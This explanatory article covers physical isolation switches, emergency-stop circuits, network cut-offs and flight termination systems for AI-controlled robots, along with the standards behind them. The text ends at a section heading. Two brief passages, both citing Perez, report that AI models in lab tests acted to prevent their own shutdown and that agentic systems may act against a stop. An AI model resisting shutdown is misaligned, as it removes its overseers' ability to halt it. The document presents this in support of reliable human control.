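# Physical isolation switches for AI-controlled devices, and laws against disabling them

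## What a physical isolation switch is

A physical isolation switch is a device that disconnects a machine from its power supply, its communication links or both, and keeps it disconnected until someone restores the connection. Such switches matter to AI policy because AI now runs machines that move. Lawyers and engineers call these machines "physical AI". They use a model to turn sensor data into motion. Osborne Clarke's *Beyond Software* (2026), a law firm's overview of the field, gives warehouse transport robots, humanoids in patient care and four-legged search robots as examples. Politicians more often speak of a "kill switch", a loose name for any means of shutting down an AI system, physical or not. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* lists an AI Kill Switch Act and an AI Emergency Button Act among the bills before the US Congress. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should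 Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it remains unclear who would trigger such a switch and what it would shut off. The second question is easiest to answer for a single machine.

### Four places to cut

A warehouse robot that moves carts might have a battery, motors, an on-board computer and a wireless link to a hosted model, meaning an AI model that runs in a data centre and answers over a network. The hosted model picks the next destination, and the on-board computer plans a path and steers round obstacles. Often a smaller processor sits between that computer and the motors. The indoor robot in Clearpath Robotics' *Ridgeback User Manual*, for instance, pairs an ordinary computer running Ubuntu with a microcontroller that controls the motors and monitors the power supply. A person who wants to stop the warehouse robot can cut power to the motors or the computer, disconnect the wireless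 link, or shut down the hosted model, but each of these leaves other parts of the system running.

Motor power is the obvious thing to cut first, since the motors do the damage. The usual control is an emergency stop, which a person triggers with a single action to halt dangerous motion, usually without isolating the whole machine. The *LD Cart Transporter User's Guide* says that the red button on Omron's cart-carrying robot removes motor power after one second, which gives the software time to stop the robot. The computer and the hosted model stay on, so the model can keep sending destinations, though the robot cannot drive to them. To restart the robot, someone twists the button to release it and then enables the motors, which can be done with a software command.

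The battery also stays live during an emergency stop. On another Omron robot, the HD-1500, staff can release the wheel brakes to push the machine by hand, but only while an emergency stop is pressed in, and the release draws on the battery, according to the *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual*. For a fire or collision near the charging station, the manual therefore goes beyond the emergency stop and requires staff to turn off the main disconnect switch, and also the charger's power supply box in case a stopped robot is still docked there.

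Cutting the computer's power shuts down the local planner but leaves the motors powered. What the motors do next depends on the electronics between them and the computer. Husarion's *lynx emu* describes a design in which a separate unit monitors messages from the built-in computer. When the messages stop, the unit immediately stops the motor drivers and latches the emergency stop. A robot without that rule might continue with its last command. Some makers divide the power supplies further. Pollen Robotics' *Stop Reachy* lists four steps for turning one robot off completely: shut down the computer from a dashboard, press the emergency stop to cut power to the motors, press a button on the robot's back to cut power to the computer and its USB devices, and switch off the wheeled base.

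If a robot loses its link but still has power, it can keep following the last instruction it received. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (Liu, Ohsita and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small robot of this kind. A stand-in for the hosted model supplied waypoints five to six metres apart, and a local controller drove to each one at no more than 0.22 metres a second. A robot that reaches its waypoint before the next one arrives waits there. At top speed, a robot that lost its link just after receiving a waypoint five metres away would keep driving for about 23 seconds. A real warehouse robot would be faster, so it would stop sooner but still travel the full five metres.

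Even robots with the same body can differ in how much intelligence they lose when their internet connection is cut. In *ECHO* (2026), a cloud server turns a written instruction into a sequence of movements and sends it to a humanoid, the Unitree G1, where an on-board controller works out the joint positions. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports a trial of the G1 with a language model served locally and no cloud computing. Cutting the internet connection would stop the first robot from receiving new movements but would take nothing from the second, and a bystander could not tell the two apart by looking.

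The last cut is made in the data centre, by switching off the hosted model. This affects the robot in the same way as a dead link. It stops receiving replies but still finishes the current leg of its route. Other users can lose the service too, because one model may be answering every robot in the building and many customers outside it. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, writes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a model only produces output, which becomes an action through the program that runs that output. Switching off the model does not recall an instruction that has already reached that program.

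### Stopping, isolating and shutting down

Isolating a machine means opening a gap in its power supply or communication link that stays open until a person closes it. Stopping a machine ends its motion, and shutting it down ends its programs, as when someone clicks the button on Reachy's dashboard. People use the three terms interchangeably, which can be dangerous when someone works near a blade. According to Burro's *Disengage power*, the emergency stop on the company's Cortador mower sends a stop command to the blades. This does not isolate them, so before anyone inspects the motors, Burro wants them to turn a breaker switch or pull out a power connector. The blades then cannot start until someone restores the connection.

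AI researchers use "off-switch" more broadly. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines it as a mechanism that allows the effective shutdown of a system. A software command could meet that definition. According to the statement, shutdown can be hard even when the system doesn't resist, because the system may be running in many places at once or may be in the middle of a task, such as driving, that something else has to take over.

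As the driving example shows, a halted machine can still be dangerous. Engineers therefore specify a safe state, the condition in which people can leave a halted machine without its causing harm. A cart robot on a flat floor is in a safe state when it stands still with its motors off. Other robots can cause harm when they stop or lose power. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the examples of a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride and falls, and a robot that loses power and lets go of its load. The legs of Rainbow Robotics' RBQ robot do not lock when the power goes off, so it can still slide or roll on a slope or staircase, and the company's *emergency stop procedures* warn people to approach it only from a safe direction. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the operator's device for the four-legged robot Spot can either cut motor power immediately or have the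 robot first try to stop and sit down. Machinery standards also distinguish an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop.

A fail-safe design puts a machine into its safe state when power or signal is lost, without any further command. Spot's remote stop works this way. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, one or more registered devices must keep checking in with the robot, which turns off its motor power if a device misses a check-in. The HD-1500's brakes appear to work the same way, since releasing them requires battery power. In the trial of the locally run humanoid, the AI-controlled robot also withheld movement when the experimenters disconnected its camera, rather than act on an old picture. They tested this only once, so the result shows that the behaviour is possible but is little evidence of how often it would occur.

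Calling a switch "fail-safe" assumes that the machine is safe without power. Boston Dynamics warns that abruptly cutting power makes its Spot robot drop. A legged robot on a staircase may have no state that is both unpowered and safe, in which case the designer has to choose which risk to accept.

### Why the separation should be physical

Spot has both a software stop and a physical one, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*. The software stop triggers if the robot stops receiving signals, but a program on the robot still has to detect this and act on it. Since version 3.3 of Spot's software, an operator can also run the robot without the software stop. The physical stop is a button on the robot. According to Boston Dynamics' *SPOT User Manual*, it mechanically disconnects the motor power, and only a person can activate it, by pressing it by hand.

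The case for the button is that it does not depend on the software. A stop command works only if the software is running, has no fault in the relevant part and carries the command out. The software may have crashed, or someone may have altered it. In laboratory tests that Perez reviews, AI models have acted to prevent their own shutdown. The button opens a contact, leaving a gap in the circuit that current cannot cross, whatever the program computes. The contact can fail to open, but engineers can test for that without predicting what an AI model will do.

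Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the system cannot alter or get around, but not that they must all be electrical. He argues that the program that carries out a model's output is conventional software, so revoking its password or closing its account will also halt it. That seems right for an agent that sends emails. The argument is weaker for a battery-powered robot, because its battery and local controller can keep the wheels turning without an account.

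Perez also offers some evidence that machines tend to lack the hardware needed to stop them. He had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. When a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional if the harm was informational, economic or societal, and mostly the technical means of stopping if the harm was physical. Reported incidents are not a fair sample of all incidents, and machine coding of news reports is imprecise, so the contrast between types of harm deserves more weight than the 80 per cent figure.

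Whether a red button is an isolation switch depends on its wiring, which most people who might need to press it will never have seen. Pressing the button does not always open a contact. Burro's emergency stop sends a command. Omron's cart robot leaves software in control for one more second. On Husarion's robot, a small hardware switch determines whether software can change the stop state.

An open contact also guarantees a stop only for the machine that contains it. The emergency stop button on Agilent's BenchBot laboratory robot halts only that robot, and the *BenchBot Robot User Guide* directs staff to a separate, system-wide button to stop the other devices around it. In the warehouse, if someone opens the motor contact on one cart robot, the rest of the fleet keeps driving and the hosted model keeps sending them waypoints. Cutting off the hosted model does not affect any robot that has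 its own model. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down", Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro about AI in general, which runs on phones, laptops, networks and data centres.

Someone also has to press the button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing tightened around his throat. By Perez's account, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

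Perez's four types of stop help explain why some systems are harder to stop than others. The escalator is the simplest, because anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and stopping is generally safe. A process plant contains heat, pressure and reacting chemicals, so trained operators must shut it down in a set order; an abrupt halt can cause the release they are trying to prevent. On a railway, stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do, so drivers, signallers and controllers must coordinate. The fourth type is agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. Its activity is spread across models, programs and cloud services, and several parties can each stop a part but none can stop the whole. The system may also act against the stop.

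The same warehouse robot can fall under any of these. Alone on a flat floor, it is like the escalator. Halfway up a ramp with a heavy load, it needs a shutdown sequence, like the plant. In a fleet that shares narrow aisles, it behaves like a train. If it takes its destinations from a hosted model, part of the system is in a building that warehouse workers can't enter. A proposal to rely on isolation switches, or to require them by law, has to work in all of these settings. That depends on whether the switch works when someone presses it, who vouches for it beforehand, and whether punishing people who disable such switches helps keep them working.

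## How an emergency stop cuts power to a machine

A red button on a warehouse robot stops the wheels through a chain of parts, and a fault in any one of them could leave the motors running. Engineers therefore use a fairly standard circuit in which each part protects against some way that another can fail. Presses, conveyors and robot arms use the same circuit, and nothing about it is specific to AI.

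### From the button to the brake

The button latches, staying in until someone twists or pulls it out. Without the latch, the stop would end when the person let go, and people who hit such a button are often jumping back from the machine.

An emergency stop button has normally closed contacts, which stay closed and carry a small current while the machine runs. Pressing the button opens the contacts and cuts the current, which stops the machine. A broken wire also cuts the current, so the machine stops and someone has to find out why. If pressing the button switched a current on instead, a broken wire would go unnoticed until someone pressed the button and the machine kept running.

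A surge of current can also weld the contacts together. Many ordinary switches use a spring to pull the contacts apart, and the spring may be too weak to break a weld. An emergency stop button has a rigid link instead, so the force of the hand drives the contacts open. Engineers call this direct opening. It does not help if the contact block has come loose from the back of the button, because pressing the button then leaves the contacts shut. Some makers add another contact that opens when the block falls off.

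A short circuit in the wiring could let current bypass an open contact, so the button usually has two contacts, each in its own circuit, or channel. Either channel can stop the machine alone. The second channel helps little if the first failure goes unnoticed, and a button with one failed channel feels the same as a working one. Both channels therefore run to a safety relay, a module that allows power to the motors only while current flows in both. If only one channel opens, the relay cuts the power and blocks a restart. Many safety relays also send test pulses down the wires to detect a short circuit between the channels.

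The relay's own contacts can weld shut. Makers therefore put two in series, so that one can still break the circuit if the other sticks. They also link each one mechanically to a checking contact, which cannot close while the contact it checks is welded. The relay will not switch on again unless the checking contacts have closed. If one contact welds, the machine still stops, but it cannot restart until the relay is repaired.

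This scheme has a known gap when installers wire several buttons in series to one relay, as they often do. If one button has a channel that fails to open, the relay detects the mismatch when someone presses that button, and locks out. If someone then presses and releases a healthy button on the same line, both channels open and close together, so the relay may clear the fault and return the bad button to service. Engineers call this fault masking. Manufacturers have to account for the remaining risk, expressed as a failure rate, when they certify the machine.

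The relay can cut power to a motor either by opening a pair of contactors, heavy switches in the motor's supply line, or by signaling the motor drive, the electronics that feed the motor. A typical robot motor turns only because the drive switches current through its windings in a precisely timed pattern. A function called safe torque off blocks this switching, so the drive stays live but the motor produces no turning force, whatever speed the software commands.

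A machine coasts when its motor stops producing torque, and on a slope it may speed up. The last moving part in the chain is therefore a brake. On many robots, an electromagnet holds the brake open, and when the power is cut, a spring clamps it onto the shaft. But a brake can hold only what is still connected to it. In Vancouver, a broken gearbox made every braking system on a crowded escalator ineffective, according to Technical Safety BC's *Granville Station Escalator Runaway Incident* (2023). The riders' weight drove the steps too fast several times, including after someone had pressed the emergency stop.

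Twisting the emergency stop button to release it must not start the machine, because someone may still be underneath. A person has to press a separate reset button, ideally from a spot with a clear view of the danger area, and then give a start command. Many relays respond when the reset button is released rather than when it is pressed, so taping it down does not reset them. On Omron's cart robot, a software command can enable the motors once someone has released the emergency stop button. If a manufacturer let the AI planner issue that command, releasing the button would be the only step in the restart that required a person.

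### Stop categories and the general rules

The International Electrotechnical Commission sorts stops into three categories in IEC 60204-1, its standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

| Category | What happens | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes at once, and friction or brakes stop the machine | Off |
| 1 | The controls slow the machine to a halt, then power goes | Off |
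| 2 | The controls slow the machine and hold it still | On |

A category 0 stop is often not the safest option. A heavy saw blade with no brake can spin for minutes after losing power, whereas a drive that still has power can use the motor to slow the blade in seconds. A category 1 stop depends on the controls to slow the machine, so a timer outside the ordinary software removes the power after a set period, whether or not the machine has slowed. Omron's one-second delay and Spot's option of sitting down before losing power both work this way.

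A category 2 stop suits a robot that pauses when a worker walks in front of it and then carries on. It does not qualify as an emergency stop, because the machine stands still only as long as its controls keep it still. ISO 13850, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. ISO (2015) also requires that one human action trigger the stop, that the stop be available at all times, and that it override every other function of the machine. The stop must stay in force until someone resets it. ANSI, the American standards institute, permits controls other than buttons, including wires, ropes, bars, handles and uncovered foot pedals.

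An emergency stop must not disable other protection, such as a means of releasing a trapped person. In the European edition of the standard, ISO describes the stop as an addition to guards and sensors, so a maker must still fit them. ISO 13850 does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. That exception matters little for presses and conveyors, but it could matter a great deal for machines that might tip over or fall from the air when stopped.

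### How far the machine travels after the press

While the contacts open, the relay drops out and the brake closes, the machine carries on at its full speed. If that speed is *v* and the response takes a time *t*, it covers a distance *vt*. It then slows at a steady rate *a*, which takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so it covers a further *v*²/(2*a*). The stopping distance is the sum:

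*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Take a cart robot that moves at 1.5 metres a second, responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It travels 0.30 metres before the brakes bite and 0.375 metres while they work, or 0.675 metres in all. Changing one figure at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Case | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.30 m | 0.375 m | 0.675 m |
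| Response takes 0.4 s | 0.60 m | 0.375 m | 0.975 m |
| Braking at 1.5 m/s² (heavy load, slippery floor) | 0.30 m | 0.75 m | 1.05 m |
| Speed of 3 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.50 m | 2.10 m |
| Category 1 stop with a one-second delay, and the software fails to slow the robot | 1.80 m | 0.375 m | 2.175 m |

Doubling the speed more than triples the distance, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed. The last row gives the worst case for a controlled stop. If the software fails to respond to the command, the robot drives at full speed until the timer runs out, and travels three times as far as it would have after an immediate cut. Some drives avoid most of this extra distance by checking the speed throughout the slowdown and cutting the torque early if the speed isn't falling as planned.

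The formula covers only what happens after someone presses the button. A one-second delay in reacting adds another 1.5 metres, and the formula doesn't apply if the person never reacts.

### When nobody presses the button

Steven McCluskey, who died after the escalator accident near Boston, fell at Davis station shortly before five in the morning. Braddish reports in *Escalator accident* that he tried to unzip his trapped coat and pull free. More than a dozen people walked past, two of whom briefly tried to help, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). McCluskey had no pulse by the time a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

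Press accounts disagree about whether anyone had contacted the emergency services before staff arrived, but on either account pressing the stop button would have been quicker. Infobae, drawing on records that NBC Boston reviewed, reports that nobody had contacted them when the employee arrived. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called them about 18 minutes after the fall, and that this call brought the staff.

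Riders may not know that they are allowed to press an escalator's emergency stop button. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once kept its buttons unpublicised because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The fear had some basis, because an emergency stop halts the steps at once. For routine halts, Washington used a "glide stop", which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). At 0.5 metres a second, a common escalator speed, stopping over that whole distance means slowing at less than 0.1 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough for a standing rider. Instead of keeping the buttons unpublicised, some places penalise people who press them without good reason.

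When the same escalator caught a second rider on 31 July, the person ahead of her pressed the stop button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The rider had a hand injury and, Axios (2026) reported, went to hospital. The authority's campaign about the buttons may have prompted that person to act, but so may being just ahead of her on the same steps. The people who passed McCluskey were, by Perez's account, on the staircase alongside. Two incidents are too few to separate the effect of the campaign from that of where people were standing.

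For a robot that works among warehouse staff, it is practical to let sensors trigger a stop as well. A laser scanner can stop the robot when it detects a person in the way, even if no bystander understands what is happening. Engineers call this a protective stop. It handles the ordinary cases, and the emergency stop button is there for those the sensors miss.

### Why maintenance needs a different switch

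An emergency stop does not make a machine safe to work inside. *An Elevator Mechanic Helper Died When He Was Crushed in an Escalator*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes an accident in which two men were servicing an escalator. One of them dropped a control box on the floor, and the jolt closed a relay inside it. The steps began to move while his colleague was in the machinery. The first man tried to jam the steps with a steel bar but failed. A sheriff who heard the scream pressed the emergency stop, but it was too late to save the colleague.

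A supply isolator is a switch that disconnects the incoming power from the whole machine and has a handle that takes a padlock. With the supply locked off, the relay could have closed without starting anything. Each person who goes inside fits their own lock and keeps the key, so the machine cannot restart until everyone has come out. However, anyone walking past can release an emergency stop, and one that works through safe torque off leaves the drive live. ISO 13850 does not cover disconnection, although an emergency stop may include it.

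A machine still stores energy after its isolator is locked off. A raised arm can drop, compressed air can move a piston, and the capacitors in a motor drive can hold a dangerous charge for minutes. Mobile robots run on batteries, so switching off the power at the wall does not stop them, and the isolator has to sit between the battery and everything else.

An isolator makes a poor emergency stop on a large machine because it cuts the power that a drive needs for a controlled slowdown. It may also cut power to the lighting and to equipment needed to free a trapped person. On a small, simple machine, a single red handle on a yellow background can serve as both isolator and emergency stop.

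### When cutting the power does the harm

Designers can keep a gripper from dropping its load in a power cut by closing the jaws with a spring or with a screw that the load cannot turn backwards. Holding the load is harder with suction cups because they need a pump. A reserve tank and a valve can keep the vacuum for a while, but a slow leak will eventually let the load go. In process plants, engineers choose what each valve does if power fails. Springs might shut the valve that feeds a reactor and open the one that supplies its cooling water.

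A drone with four rotors has no equivalent of a brake. If someone cuts its motors at a height of ten metres, it hits the ground about 1.4 seconds later at about 50 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. A parachute reduces the impact if the drone is high enough for it to open. Landing before cutting the motors is gentler and amounts to a category 1 stop, but it requires the motors, battery and flight controller to keep working, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop.

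The worst outcome of this kind on record began on the evening of 5 July 2013, when an engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, hand brakes and air brakes together held the train there. The engineer had set seven hand brakes, on the locomotives and the two cars nearest them. He had also left on the locomotives' independent brakes, which press on the wheels only while they have air pressure. He shut down every locomotive but the first, whose compressor kept supplying the air.

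That locomotive caught fire. At 23:58, firefighters shut it down with its emergency fuel cut-off, which put the fire out. They also switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both steps followed railway instructions. With no compressor running, air began to leak from the system at about one pound per square inch a minute. At 00:58 the train started to roll. It ran for about seven miles, reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the town, where fires and explosions killed 47 people.

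According to the investigators' measurements, holding the train on that slope required about 146,700 pounds of braking force. The hand brakes supplied 48,600 pounds, a third of what was needed. At full pressure, the independent brakes supplied 215,500 pounds, more than enough on their own. By the time the train moved, leakage had reduced their force to 97,400 pounds, bringing the total to 146,000, just below the requirement.

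The engineer tested the hand brakes with the independent brakes still on, so the test could not show that too few hand brakes were set. About twelve more would have held the train without any air pressure, based on the average force that investigators measured on the surviving tank cars. In the investigators' timed trials, setting eighteen hand brakes took eight minutes longer than setting seven.

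Trains also have a second set of air brakes that seems fail-safe, because a drop in pressure along the train applies them on every car. The engineer had released these for the night. The falling pressure might still have applied them, but they respond to a sudden loss, and the pressure fell too slowly. When investigators drained a tank car's brake pipe over 75 minutes, its brakes never engaged. Turning off the breakers did not trigger them either. The brakes that were on were unsuited to a long wait without power.

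Shutting down the engine was one of many causes; investigators counted 18 factors, according to Progressive Railroading's *TSB finds 18 factors caused Lac-Megantic derailment, calls for additional safety measures* (2014). The shutdown was a correct response to a fire, but it removed something the train needed to stay still, and the firefighters had no obvious way to tell. Someone who stops a loaded robot on a ramp could be in the same position. The robot will roll if its motors were holding it, but it will stay put if a spring closes its brakes, as seems to be the case on Omron's HD-1500.

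### Robots that need power to stand

Industrial robot standards were developed for arms bolted to the floor, which can lose power safely if their joints have brakes. The main one, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. The new edition states more explicitly how reliable a robot's safety functions have to be and includes earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, but it does not specify what a walking robot should do when someone presses the emergency stop button. A notice from BSI, the British standards body, on the proposal for a new standard says that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and the one for service robots excludes industrial sites.

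The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill that gap. It covers industrial robots that balance by active control and, according to ISO, "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, open to comment from national experts. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting. If the group keeps to that schedule, the standard will appear in mid-2028, and companies that deploy humanoids before then will have no finished ISO standard that addresses how humanoids fall.

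The draft excludes airborne robots, robots in homes and public places, and robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. ISO notes that a parallel draft for other industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, excludes balancing robots. That draft was at an even earlier stage in June. ISO 13482, which dates from 2014, covers service robots. ISO (2024) put a revision out for comment but had not published the final version by April 2026.

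Until those texts are final, a humanoid's designer has to choose between an immediate power cut, which makes the robot collapse, and a controlled crouch, which requires a working balance controller. A fault in that controller may be why someone pressed the button. A timer that cuts the power whether or not the robot has finished crouching limits how long a faulty robot can thrash, but a robot that crouches too slowly will still fall. With either design, people need to stay at least the robot's height away, since it can topple in any direction. A button on the robot's body is within that distance. A handheld button lets the operator stay clear, but the stop then depends on a radio link.

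## Cutting radio and network links, and stopping a machine from a distance

A hosted model's instructions often reach a robot by radio, as does the signal from a handheld stop button. Cutting the robot's communications to disconnect the model may therefore also disable the stop button, so it matters what the robot does when the signals stop.

### Switches, air gaps and one-way links

A switch that cuts a radio's power supply stops it from sending or receiving, whatever the software does. Aeroplane mode on a phone is weaker, because software turns the radio off and can turn it back on. Even a sliding switch on the case may only send a signal to the firmware instead of cutting the power.

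A switch that cuts one radio leaves every other connection open. A delivery robot might have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, a mobile-phone modem and a separate radio for its handheld controller. If the switch cuts power only to the Wi-Fi, the hosted model can stay connected through the phone network. When the Wi-Fi is off, the robot should disappear from the router's list of devices, and an instrument that detects radio transmissions should find none. These checks can miss a radio that is still receiving, because it transmits almost nothing. A technician can confirm that the power is off by measuring the voltage at the radio itself. Most users can't do that, so a radio on a plug-in module that they can pull out is easier to trust.

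An air gap is the absence of any connection, wired or wireless, between a machine and outside networks. It blocks every command that would have to cross a network, so an air-gapped machine must run its own model on board or do without one. It doesn't block what people bring in on memory sticks used for updates or on technicians' laptops. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, could spread on memory sticks and so reach computers with no network connection. Checking an air gap means listing and inspecting every port, cable and radio. The check may soon be out of date, since a phone that a worker plugs in to charge can connect the machine to a network.

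A data diode is a link that physically allows data to pass in only one direction. In a common design, a light source on one side shines down an optical fibre to a sensor on the other. The sending side has no sensor and the receiving side has no light source, so data can't travel back. Many ordinary network connections fail over such a link because the receiver has to confirm what it gets and the sender resends anything unconfirmed. A computer on the sending side therefore supplies the confirmations, and another on the receiving side rebuilds the stream. The receiver can't request missing data, so the sender adds redundant data or transmits everything more than once.

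The diode's direction determines what it blocks. If it points out of a factory, engineers elsewhere can monitor the robots' speeds and temperatures, but no outside command can come in over that link, including a remote stop. If it points inwards, the factory can receive updates without leaking data, but the diode doesn't block malicious updates. A buyer can check that the fibre has a light source at only one end, try to send data backwards, and look for other cables that bypass the diode. A firewall that permits traffic in only one direction is not equivalent, because it enforces the rule in software.

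### Machines that carry on without a link

Cutting communications eventually halts a robot that depends on a hosted model, but not one that carries its own. WBD's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that disconnecting users from a data centre is enough to shut down hosted AI. Shutting down a local device requires some form of remote access, and works only if the user hasn't altered the device to prevent it. The operator has to send the shutdown command before cutting the link, because the command can't reach the device afterwards.

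A robot may also switch to a smaller on-board model when it can't reach its hosted one. Cutting the link then leaves the robot running on the weaker model. An owner can check for this by disconnecting the robot in an empty area and watching it for longer than its stored instructions could last.

Makers program a response to a lost link in advance, and four are common:

| Response | What must still work | How it can go wrong |
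|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brakes | The robot blocks a fire exit or a level crossing |
| Hold position | Motors, position sensing, battery | The battery runs down while a drone hovers |
| Return to the start | Motors, navigation, enough battery for the trip | The drone hits a crane that was not there on the way out |
| Land | Motors, height sensing | The drone comes down on a road, on water or on a person |

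Drone makers often combine several responses to a lost link, so that the drone hovers briefly in case the link returns, then flies home, and lands early if the battery is low. All three responses leave the on-board software in control, which doesn't help if someone cut the link because that software was misbehaving.

### When silence means stop

A wireless stop button is safer if the machine stops whenever it loses the handset's signal, as with the remote stop on Boston Dynamics' Spot. If the button instead has to send a "stop" message, a flat handset battery or a machine out of range will keep the message from arriving, and the machine will keep moving. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive requires wirelessly controlled machines to stop automatically when they are not receiving correct signals, according to the trade publication Hoist Magazine.

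*Safety of machinery* (2017), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for wireless machine controls (IEC 62745), calls this a passive stop. It also requires an easy way to stop the handset from transmitting, such as a switch that forces its contacts apart or a battery that comes out without tools. When the signal returns, the machine must stay still until the operator takes a deliberate action, such as releasing a control and pressing it again. The receiver must first get a neutral message, one that commands no hazardous movement. Otherwise a crane could suddenly move because its operator was still holding the lever when the link came back.

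The receiver can itself be faulty, so a second Hoist Magazine article recommends two decoders, circuits that interpret incoming messages. Both must agree before the machine acts on a command, but either can stop the machine if the signal disappears.

Radios lose messages all the time, so a machine that stopped at every gap would hardly move. Suppose a handset sends 20 messages a second, or 72,000 an hour, and the radio loses each with probability *p*, independently of the rest. If the machine stops after *k* losses in a row, it makes about 72,000 × (1 − *p*) × *pᵏ* needless stops an hour. Waiting longer cuts that number steeply, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels further before it begins to brake:

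| Losses in a row before stopping | Delay | Extra travel | Needless stops if 1% are lost | Needless stops if 10% are lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 0.075 m | 713 an hour | 6,480 an hour |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 0.15 m | 7 an hour | 648 an hour |
| 4 | 0.2 s | 0.30 m | One in 58 days | 6 an hour |
| 8 | 0.4 s | 0.60 m | Practically none | One in 64 days |

On these figures, a delay of 0.4 seconds almost eliminates the problem. But in practice, messages are lost in bunches. A robot that drives behind steel shelving might lose a full second of messages at once, and a delay long enough to tolerate that gap adds 1.5 metres of travel. *Principles of testing and certification of wireless control equipment* (2020), the rules of the German certification body DGUV Test, says the maker's instructions should give the response time both with and without a fault. The installer needs the longer figure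 to work out how far away people must stay.

The receiver can also make the opposite mistake and accept a garbled message as valid. IEC has designers calculate how often this would happen in an hour:

Λ = *R* × *ν* × *b*

Here *R* is the chance that a garbled message passes the error checks, *ν* is the number of safety-related messages an hour and *b* is the number of receivers. *R* is calculated on the assumption that the radio corrupts one bit in every thousand, unless the designer can prove a lower rate. Λ must stay below 1 per cent of the rate of dangerous failures specified for the whole function. If a stop function is allowed to fail dangerously once in a million hours, then at 72,000 messages an hour and with one receiver, *R* must be below about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, or one message in seven trillion.

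IEC 62745 covers links between an operator's controls and a machine. It does not appear to cover a robot's link to a hosted model, so it would not require the robot to stop when it no longer receives replies from the model.

National committees finished voting in February 2026 on a draft of the next edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025). The draft explicitly requires an automatic stop in every wireless control system with safety functions. It also notes that the general standard for electrical equipment doesn't allow a wireless emergency stop to be a machine's only one, so a humanoid with a handheld wireless stop button would need another emergency stop.

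### Flight termination systems

Test ranges have the most developed remote stops, because a stray rocket can reach a town and cannot brake. A flight termination system ends the flight of a rocket, missile or drone that endangers people. The common US requirements are in the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319. Sweden's Esrange launch site applies them with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

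Range staff track the vehicle and monitor data from it. If it threatens a protected area, the safety officer sends a terminate command. An onboard receiver decodes the command and passes it directly to the devices that arm the termination hardware. On a solid-fuel rocket, explosive charges can break open the motor so that it loses pressure and thrust. On a liquid-fuel rocket, the system may rupture the tanks to scatter the propellant, or shut down the engine if the range accepts the risk of an intact rocket hitting the ground. On an aircraft, the system can move the control surfaces to prevent gliding. The Range Commanders Council requires termination to be irrevocable, whereas a person can reconnect a machine after using an isolation switch.

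A dead battery or broken wire in a factory's stop circuit stops the machine, but on a rocket the same fault could keep the explosive charges from firing, because they need power. The council therefore requires the system to work even if any other system on the vehicle fails. It generally calls for two redundant sets of equipment, called strings, each with its own power source, cables and connectors. No single failure may disable the system, with exceptions for passive parts such as antennas.

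At most rocket ranges, up to 250 milliseconds may pass between the command and the termination. A rocket moving at 1,000 metres a second covers 250 metres in that time. Tracking, displays and the officer's reaction add delay, which the range must also allow for when deciding how close the rocket may come to a protected area.

Some vehicles carry an autonomous system that compares their position with preset limits and terminates the flight without a radio command from the ground. The system relies on its own tracking and software. The council requires independent reviewers to check that software, forbids hidden features, and wants designers to consider what happens if a single bit of memory flips. The protection comes from keeping the software separate from the flight controls and testing it much more rigorously.

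A drone's response to a lost link and its remote stop have to be designed together. Under RCC 319, a remotely piloted aircraft without an autopilot must become unstable when it loses its control link, so that it falls inside the cleared area. An aircraft with an autopilot can fly on without that link, so it needs a separate termination link that takes priority over the ordinary controls. Designers may set automatic termination to trigger only when both links are lost, so that one bad connection doesn't destroy the aircraft. RCC 319 warns that some faults could stop the equipment from detecting that it has lost a valid signal.

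### What 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence means

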